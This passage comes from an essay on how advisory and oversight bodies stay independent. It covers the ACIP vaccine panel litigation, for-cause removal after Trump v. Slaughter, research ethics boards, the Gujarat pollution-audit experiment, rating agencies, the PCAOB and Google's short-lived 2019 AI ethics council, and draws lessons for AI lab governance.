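The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) suspended 13 of the committee's 15 appointments, its three votes and the January cuts. Judge Brian Murphy relied on the 1972 law's requirement that committees be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the work they have to do. He wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. He also treated the hurried selection as evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to the law. The ruling was preliminary, based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove at trial.

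The order did not reinstate any of the 17 dismissed members. The law provided a way to challenge the new committee's balance but no comparable protection for the old committee's members. With 13 appointments suspended, ACIP had too few members to hold a valid vote.

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Writing for the Justice Department, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that appointing an advisor has no legal consequences, because nothing happens until the CDC's director adopts the advice. They also objected that Murphy had suspended members he had not found unqualified, and warned that judges could end up vetting advisory appointments across the government.

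Some of the appeals judges seemed to share part of this concern. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported that at the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron thought the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was justified. ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings.

HHS has meanwhile given the committee a new charter. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), the June 2026 charter narrows ACIP's role in recommending vaccines, and HHS is taking nominations for new members until the end of December. Medical societies have published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called these "a Band-Aid", because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee. The societies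 also lack the committee's legal standing, so their recommendations do not require insurers to cover a vaccine.

A rule allowing removal only for cause would have made Kennedy justify each of the 17 dismissals, but it would not have stopped the CDC from bypassing the committee or HHS from rewriting the committee's charter.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and removal for cause

Some federal officials did have that protection. From 1914 the law allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. He told her only that her continued service did not fit his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long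 considered independent* (2026). A lower court found the firing unlawful.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. It held that the FTC's removal protection violates the constitutional separation of powers, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld that protection. Courts at first applied the older decision broadly to multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that a president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court did not let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor.

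The ruling changes little for committees like ACIP, whose members mostly had no protection against removal without cause. It matters more for any independent AI regulator Congress might create. Congress could still allow removal only for cause, but if the agency resembled the FTC, the president could probably ignore that limit.

In the United States, the separation of powers now limits how far Congress can protect most regulators from removal, but it doesn't apply to private companies. A lab can still bind itself, in a contract or a trust deed, to remove an advisor only for cause.

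### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has tried to spread the power to appoint advisors across many governments. In August 2025 its General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the UN Secretary-General then proposed the 40, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must also disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, which matters because, as Minkara notes, some of them come from the private sector and from governments.

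The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, voted against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the objection that the panel's mandate goes too far. An advantage of shared appointment is that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, could not stop the panel.

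The terms are less protective. All members serve three-year terms that end on 11 February 2029, so governments that dislike the first panel's work could replace every member at once without dismissing anyone.

The panel has to report every year. UN News' *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (2026) gave July 2026 as the deadline for its first report. The panel has since produced a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, which UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes as a shared evidence base for governments. The panel's mandate is scientific and non-political, so it can assess a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

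AI companies do not appoint the UN panel's members and cannot remove them, but they still control much of what the members can learn. The panel's task is to "synthesize and analyse existing research", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. It has no right to enter a lab or see unpublished test results, whereas the EU's scientific panel under the AI Act can ask the European Commission to demand information from a company. If a lab keeps a worrying result to itself, the UN panel's 40 experts will probably leave it out of their annual report because they won't know about it.

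## Research ethics boards: a veto that management cannot overrule

Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that review US research on human subjects, have more power than an academy, whose warnings an agency can ignore. Researchers generally can't begin a study until a board approves it, and nobody at the university or hospital running the study can approve it in the board's place.

Congress first required these boards in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service enrolled hundreds of Black men, some with syphilis, and did not offer the infected men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The main rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46). Officials call their core the Common Rule because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other departments and agencies follow some version of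 it. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) gives this explanation; it is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### Who sits on a board

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

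The board must include an outsider, but the outsider doesn't have to be present when it votes. A five-member board can meet with three people, as long as one is a non-scientist, and two of those three can approve a study. Two employees of a hospital can therefore approve the hospital's own research. The rules for research in prisons are stricter. *§ 46.304 Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires most of the board to have no association with the prison apart from serving on the board. At least one member must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

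Members don't always follow the rule on conflicts either. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Among those who reported having conflicts, 25% had voted on a study in which they had one, and 20% had not always told the board. In a similar survey ten years earlier, 45% had not always told the board.

### How the one-way veto works

A board can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it. The institution's officials may reject a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused. eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* applies the same rule to the drug and device trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, including privately funded ones.

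Suppose a drug company offers a hospital $3 million to run a trial, and the hospital's ethics board rejects it because the consent form leaves out liver damage seen in animals. The hospital's president wants the money and thinks the objection is minor. She can ask the researchers to fix the form and resubmit it, or she can give up the trial. If she could overrule the board, she could start enrolling patients despite the objection. The board's members would know this and might object only to the worst studies.

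Suppose the board approves the trial and the president cancels it because she is short of nurses. This may disappoint the researchers, but it exposes no patient to the drug, so the rules can safely let her cancel it.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials and the board would each approve 20% of dangerous studies, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If a study needs approval from both, only 4% of dangerous studies go ahead. If officials overrule the board whenever they disagree with it, the figure goes back to 20%, however careful the board is. The veto also blocks more good studies, because if officials and the board each wrongly reject 10% of them, together they reject 19%. The 4% is probably too low, since an institution that picks its own board may pick people who overlook the same things it does.

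Under the rules, a single experienced board member can approve a low-risk study, but only a full meeting can refuse one. The board must explain a refusal in writing and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm, and any suspension must be reported promptly to the government. The minutes must record the votes and summarise disputes. Federal officials can inspect the minutes, but the board doesn't have to publish them.

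An AI advisor would want a broader veto than research ethics boards have. HHS tells boards to weigh the risks of the research itself, but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A board reviewing an experiment with a dangerous virus would therefore consider whether volunteers might fall ill, but not whether someone might later use the results to make a weapon. Many of the worries about frontier AI are about such later effects.

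The Common Rule also doesn't give board members fixed terms or protect them from removal, so a university that can't overrule a board's veto can still decline to reappoint a member it finds difficult.

### The fake device of 2009

The organization that wants a study approved usually runs the ethics board or pays it. Universities and hospitals run most boards, and they earn money and prestige from the research. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, get most of their income from review fees. Auditors have a similar problem because their clients pay them, and the next section covers the evidence on it.

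In 2009 GAO told Congress how it had tested the independent boards. Its investigators invented a device for use after surgery, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, they called the product Adhesiabloc and based it on a real one withdrawn from the market. They sent the plan for a human trial to three boards that seemed to require little initial paperwork, which was why they chose them.

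*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how three boards responded to investigators' plan for a medical device trial. Two boards raised so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and a member of the other called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, then approved the trial by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody checked the FDA's public database.

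Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, approved the fake protocol. Representative Bart Stupak accused it of caring more about its finances than about patients. BioWorld reported Coast's reply that it was the victim of a fraud, that no real sponsor had ever deceived it this way, and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Coast soon announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

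Three boards are too few to show how common such approvals were, and GAO had looked for lenient ones. The two that objected were also independent boards that depended on fees, so such dependence doesn't necessarily make a board careless. But a company needs only one approval, so if it can try several boards, the most lenient one decides whether the trial goes ahead.

### Commercial boards and their owners

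GAO found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of US boards. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure, because universities and hospitals were running fewer trials, but the share had already reached 41% in 2020.

Two companies backed by private-equity firms, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data. Both companies grew by merging with and buying other boards. Private-equity investors usually aim to sell a company at a profit within a few years. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could distract these boards from possible harm to volunteers.

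Speed is a large part of what independent boards sell. Two of them told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside institutions took about 18 weeks. A faster review isn't necessarily worse, because independent boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, whereas boards inside institutions tend to rely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards may also spend time improving a study's design, which is useful but goes beyond checking whether the study will hurt anyone.

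The boards' defence is that they keep the people who judge studies away from the people who sell reviews. Independent boards in GAO's sample described rules of this kind:

- Board members may not own shares in the company.
- Sales staff may not sit on the board or attend its meetings.
- Investors may not see which studies the board is reviewing.

One outside expert told GAO that staff at private-equity-backed boards were well trained and well resourced, and two boards without such owners credited the private-equity-backed boards with making training available across the field.

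These firewalls deal with the motives of individual members but do less about the company's incentives, since its managers choose the members and it loses business if clients find the board too strict. But a big review company has many clients and can afford to lose one, while an AI evaluator usually can't.

GAO's evidence is not enough to show whether the defence is right. GAO looked at only 11 boards, six of them independent, and some experts said there was little evidence that the recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions. Four of the five hosted boards made routine visits to research sites, or had colleagues do so, compared with two of the six independent ones. Two independent boards that made no routine visits said they expected sponsors, their paying clients, to monitor the sites and report problems.

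In *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), the senators who had requested GAO's report blamed private equity for worsening conflicts of interest. They may be right, but nobody has measured the effect, and the FDA and the HHS office that oversees ethics boards had never assessed how well any type of board protects people.

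The FDA and the HHS office inspect few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office aimed for three or four routine ones a year. Spread evenly over the roughly 1,800 organisations that run boards, the FDA's inspections would reach each one about every 13 years. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief from the American foundation Arnold Ventures, says that the agencies rely largely on boards to report their own violations.

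Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld have proposed non-profit boards independent of research institutions, according to Penn Medicine. Such boards would have no shareholders or host university. But a non-profit funded by review fees would still need clients, so its funding source matters as much as its legal form.

### Data and safety monitoring boards

An IRB mostly judges a study's plan, before the results are known. Many large trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results as they come in. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's trial staff don't know who is getting the new drug, but the monitoring board can see the results for each group. It can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

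The board's members need rules for when a result should concern them, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a drug has no effect and the board tests the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is about 14%. Before seeing any data, boards therefore usually agree on stricter thresholds for early checks. Agreeing in advance also makes it harder to argue afterwards that a bad result doesn't count.

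Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol, shows how this can work. About 15,000 patients took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. At the end of November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive was still praising torcetrapib to investors. Days later, the monitoring board reported that 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug on 2 December, after spending about $800 million on it.

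The board had no power to order Pfizer to stop the trial. But unlike most advisors, it knew more than the organisation it advised about the matter in question, the trial's results. Pfizer's managers could hardly press it to play down a result they hadn't seen, and once they had been told about the deaths, continuing would have been very hard to defend to regulators, review boards or a court.

The Pfizer case was also unusually clear, because deaths are easy to count and Pfizer had a good comparison group. A board that had found a slight rise in headaches would have had a harder time, and so might an AI evaluator with an ambiguous test result.

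### What depends on the law

A lab could easily copy the one-way veto into the charter of a company ethics board, but much of what makes hospitals obey the veto would be missing.

| Feature | What the law adds for research boards | What a company's promise leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the work starts | Federal agencies may fund covered research only if the institution certifies that a board has approved it | Management can start anyway and accept the bad publicity |
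| No overruling a refusal | The institution cannot change the regulation | Management may be able to rewrite the charter |
| At least one outside member | Every board has to have one | The company can leave the seat empty |
| Notice of a suspension | The board's suspension must reach federal officials | The company can decide who hears about it |

The law allows exceptions, but they are harder to make without public notice. A department head can waive parts of the Common Rule for particular research but must normally publish a notice giving the reasons. If a board breaks the FDA's rules, the regulations on eCFR allow the agency to make it withhold approval of new studies or stop new people from joining existing ones.

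GAO's investigators also set up a fake review board, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve an extra clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and the investigators turned the company away. Kutz explained that the fake board could have let the work begin at the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates.

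Some of the other protections were never required by law. The Common Rule and the FDA's rules don't require boards to manage organisation-wide conflicts of interest, so the firewalls between sales staff and reviewers are mostly the companies' own policy. Monitoring boards are largely voluntary too. The FDA requires them for some emergency research on patients who can't consent, but in most company-funded trials the sponsor decides whether to have one, and it usually chooses and pays the members. An AI lab could adopt either arrangement without a new law. To copy the monitoring board properly, it would have to let outsiders see some test results before its own managers do.

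## Auditors and rating agencies paid by the firms they judge

Research ethics boards that depend on review fees have a motive to be lenient with their clients, but nobody has measured whether they are. Researchers have measured this for pollution auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, kept the old rules at others, and compared the auditors' reports with separate measurements of the pollution.

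### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

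The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

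### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories in this part of the audit scheme around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
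- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

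Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check their work.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

At factories under the old rules, the colleges found that 56% of readings were within the legal limit. Auditors had reported about 85%, so roughly 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For soot and dust, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that readings just below the limit attracted less attention from the regulator than implausibly low ones.

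The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories they did not depend on for payment. More honest firms joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

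The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

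### Why no single part gets the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together and added accuracy pay for everyone in the second year. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. The 80% figure comes from the end of the second year, so it reflects all four parts.

| Part of the package | Why it might fail alone |
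|---|---|
| Random assignment | If the fee is below the cost of an audit, the auditor may still skip measurements |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Factories can still choose the most lenient auditor |
| Higher pay | The auditor can keep the extra money and report as before |
| Random re-checks | An auditor with a name for leniency still wins repeat business |

Two findings give some evidence about the separate effects. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old rules. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of accuracy pay, and the evidence on re-checks is tentative.

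The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a pooled fund alone would make reviewers honest. In the earlier formula for the cost of candour, p × F × N, random assignment reduces p, the chance that a critical report will lose the auditor the job. Re-checks and accuracy pay penalize false reports, an effect the formula leaves out. They only work if someone else can measure the result again. A college can return to the same chimney ten days later, but checking an evaluator's report on an AI model would require access to the same model and some agreement on what counts as dangerous.

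The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat still adopted much of the system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee paid by factories, and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor.

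In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave the size of the audit fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines. If those guidelines let companies negotiate the fee, auditors might still have a reason to please the companies they audit.

### Standard and Poor's changes who pays

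Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to study how charging issuers affects ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

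Moody's served as the comparison group because companies paid it throughout those years. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging companies in 1974, then rose until the two no longer differed. If safer companies explained the rise, Moody's ratings should have risen too.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which was for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or came from companies with weaker credit.

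Ratings rose in the study, but the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong. Nobody could measure a bond's true risk in 1974 as directly as the colleges in Gujarat could measure pollution. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and judged the ratings by what happened to the companies afterwards. Agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired.

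On this view, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it knew too little. The pattern across bonds doesn't show whether this is right, since private information may be most useful for judging weaker companies, whose ratings also rose. Payment could have made the agency both better informed and more generous. The bond evidence against letting companies pay their reviewers is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

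### Reputation and knowledge of the client

A rating agency damages its reputation if it gives its top grade to a company about to go bankrupt, and that risk may influence it more than the fee does. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a study of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015, in which the agencies were much less likely to misjudge high-risk companies that later went bankrupt. Sam Bonsall, one of the researchers, attributed this to concern for reputation, though he accepted that payment by issuers could still distort some ratings.

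Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Payment by investors doesn't guarantee a better rating. But the agencies differ in their staff and methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than a study of one agency before and after a change in who pays it.

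Reputation is best at keeping auditors honest when their mistakes become public. A bankruptcy is public, but a false pollution reading can stay hidden unless someone repeats the measurement. False reports were common in Gujarat, despite some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more. Because factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency was also valuable to an auditor.

A stronger objection to assigned auditors is that they may know the firm less well. An auditor in Gujarat could do the job in three day-long visits, but a financial auditor has to learn a large company's books, and if the auditor changed every year, each new one would have to start over. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A company that could neither end the term early nor choose the next auditor would still have little leverage over the current one. It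 might volunteer less information to an auditor it hadn't chosen, but a legal right to documents and explanations could partly make up for that.

### The American rules after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen could have lost both fees by challenging the accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

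The act took the choice of auditor away from managers. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* sets out the resulting rules for companies listed on stock exchanges. A committee of independent directors must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, who reports directly to it. But the US Code still requires the company to provide the money, in an amount the committee decides. The committee's members also sit on the board, so they may share the company's interest in avoiding a scandal.

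The act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems. The company's audit committee must approve most of the services that remain legal. These rules reduce how much money an auditor can lose by upsetting a client, although the audit fee may still be large.

The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. A new partner may look at the accounts afresh but still has colleagues who want to keep the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, argued that companies should have to change audit firms, but Congress did not require it. Gujarat's old three-year limit suggests that changing firms is not enough if the company chooses the next one.

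Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set audit standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations. Its inspections are the nearest American equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks. The US system does not assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool.

The PCAOB does have a version of pooled funding for itself. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the law requires companies and brokers to cover its budget, apart from what it collects in registration and annual fees. Companies generally pay if their shares are worth more than $75 million. A formula in the US Code (2021) sets each company's share:

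company's payment = total due from companies × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies)

The PCAOB inspects company audits and is funded by a levy on those companies in proportion to their value. A company that makes up 1% of the combined value pays 1% of the total, whatever the inspectors find in its audit. It can't withhold the money or switch to a more lenient overseer. The levy therefore protects the PCAOB's independence from the companies. But it does not pay the auditors, so they still have a reason to please their clients.

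### The PCAOB in 2026

The levy does not protect the PCAOB from the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. The SEC could once remove members only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. The SEC has now removed four of the five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects.

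The PCAOB had already survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports that in January the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and a levy of $306 million, down 18.4%. According to CFO Dive, the chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%, cuts that Congress could not make to a sitting federal judge's pay.

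Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, defended the SEC's control of the PCAOB's budget as a check on the board's power over audit firms. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes him as saying that the levy works as a tax on public companies. That is a fair reason for someone to review the spending, and the cuts don't show that the SEC objected to any particular inspection. But the SEC now controls the PCAOB's appointments, removals and money.

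The PCAOB has since proposed withdrawing some of the quality control rules it adopted in 2024, including one that requires the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. In November the PCAOB adopted a five-year plan that includes overhauling its inspections. It also adopted a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

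## Google's advisory council of 2019 and DeepMind's health reviewers

Most advisory bodies at AI companies exist only because the company decided to have one, while audit firms and the PCAOB operate under laws that the companies they check cannot repeal. Google and DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, ended two advisory bodies between November 2018 and April 2019. DeepMind's panel of health reviewers had published two annual reports, and Google's advisory council had never met.

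### Nine days in 2019

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of ethical commitments, after employees rebelled against its military work. On 26 March 2019, according to Time, it introduced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to help it apply the principles.

Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members. Five were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

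The council was to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times during 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. In its announcement, Google gave the council no power over any project and didn't explain how it had chosen the members or on what grounds it could remove them.

Two of the members quickly drew objections. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that Gibbens was contentious because her company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. James caused more anger because her think tank opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing that the council was not "the right forum" for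 him to do this work. By the evening of 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter of protest, and employee signatures later reached nearly 2,500.

On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, writing that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Google said it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

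Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that members were going to spend a whole day at the council's first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, their laughter or how they use a pen on a tablet. The council never gave any advice, so nobody can tell how Google would have treated advice it disliked.

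### Why the council collapsed

Bryson and the experts journalists consulted afterwards disagreed about what went wrong. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* blamed the way Google chose the members. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University wanted Google to publish its selection criteria.

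Google told Bryson its criteria for choosing members. It wanted people from varied backgrounds who knew things it didn't, would say exactly what they thought and would change their minds when they learned something new. But it hadn't made these criteria public, and it was slow to tell members who their colleagues would be. Bryson defended the council but was unhappy with the process. According to DIGIT, she told the *Telegraph* that she didn't think Google had done "a very good job" and that she couldn't understand the lack of transparency.

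If Google had published a provisional list of members for public comment, as the US National Academies do for their committees, it would have heard the objections to James before committing to her. The dispute might still have happened, since the staff letter was mainly about James's views and Google might have appointed her despite the complaints.

Other experts thought the council was too weak. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, argued that it needed the authority to refuse projects. The philosopher Evan Selinger wanted it to have clear institutional powers, partly because he thought the AI Principles were so flexible that Google could follow them without any real sacrifice. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change products that Google was developing all the time. Bryson replied that ATEAC was an advisory council and not an ethics board, and that nobody had meant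 it to control Google.

These criticisms may be right about what the council would have achieved, but they don't explain why it ended, because it closed before it could have used any powers. A stronger council might have provoked a larger protest, since James would then have had a vote on real projects. The lack of a charter did leave basic questions open, including who would report on the council's work, which would matter a lot to an advisor with criticisms to make. Google said in its announcement that it would publish a summary, while MIT Technology Review reported that the council would write reports itself.

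Bryson mostly blamed the protest. She thought Google had assembled exactly the outspoken group it wanted, and that everyone would be less safe because the group never met, including the disadvantaged communities its critics said they were defending. There is a reasonable case for political breadth on such a council, because a company whose products reach billions of people needs to hear from some people its own staff would never invite.

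The critics replied that James brought more than a conservative perspective. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, accused her of open hatred of transgender people, and argued that automated decisions were likely to harm politically marginal groups most. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have chosen James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, since Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the time of the launch. The timing is weak evidence for this, because James also fits the criteria Google described to Bryson.

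The protest clearly triggered the closure, but the employees had only asked Google to remove James. Google could have kept her and defended the choice, or removed her and continued with the six other members who remained after Acquisti left.

Dropping her would have done harm too, by showing the other six that they could lose their seats if enough employees disliked their opinions. A rule allowing removal only for cause would have prevented this, but it would also have made a careless appointment much harder to undo. A company that gives its advisors this protection therefore has more reason to consult people before appointing anyone.

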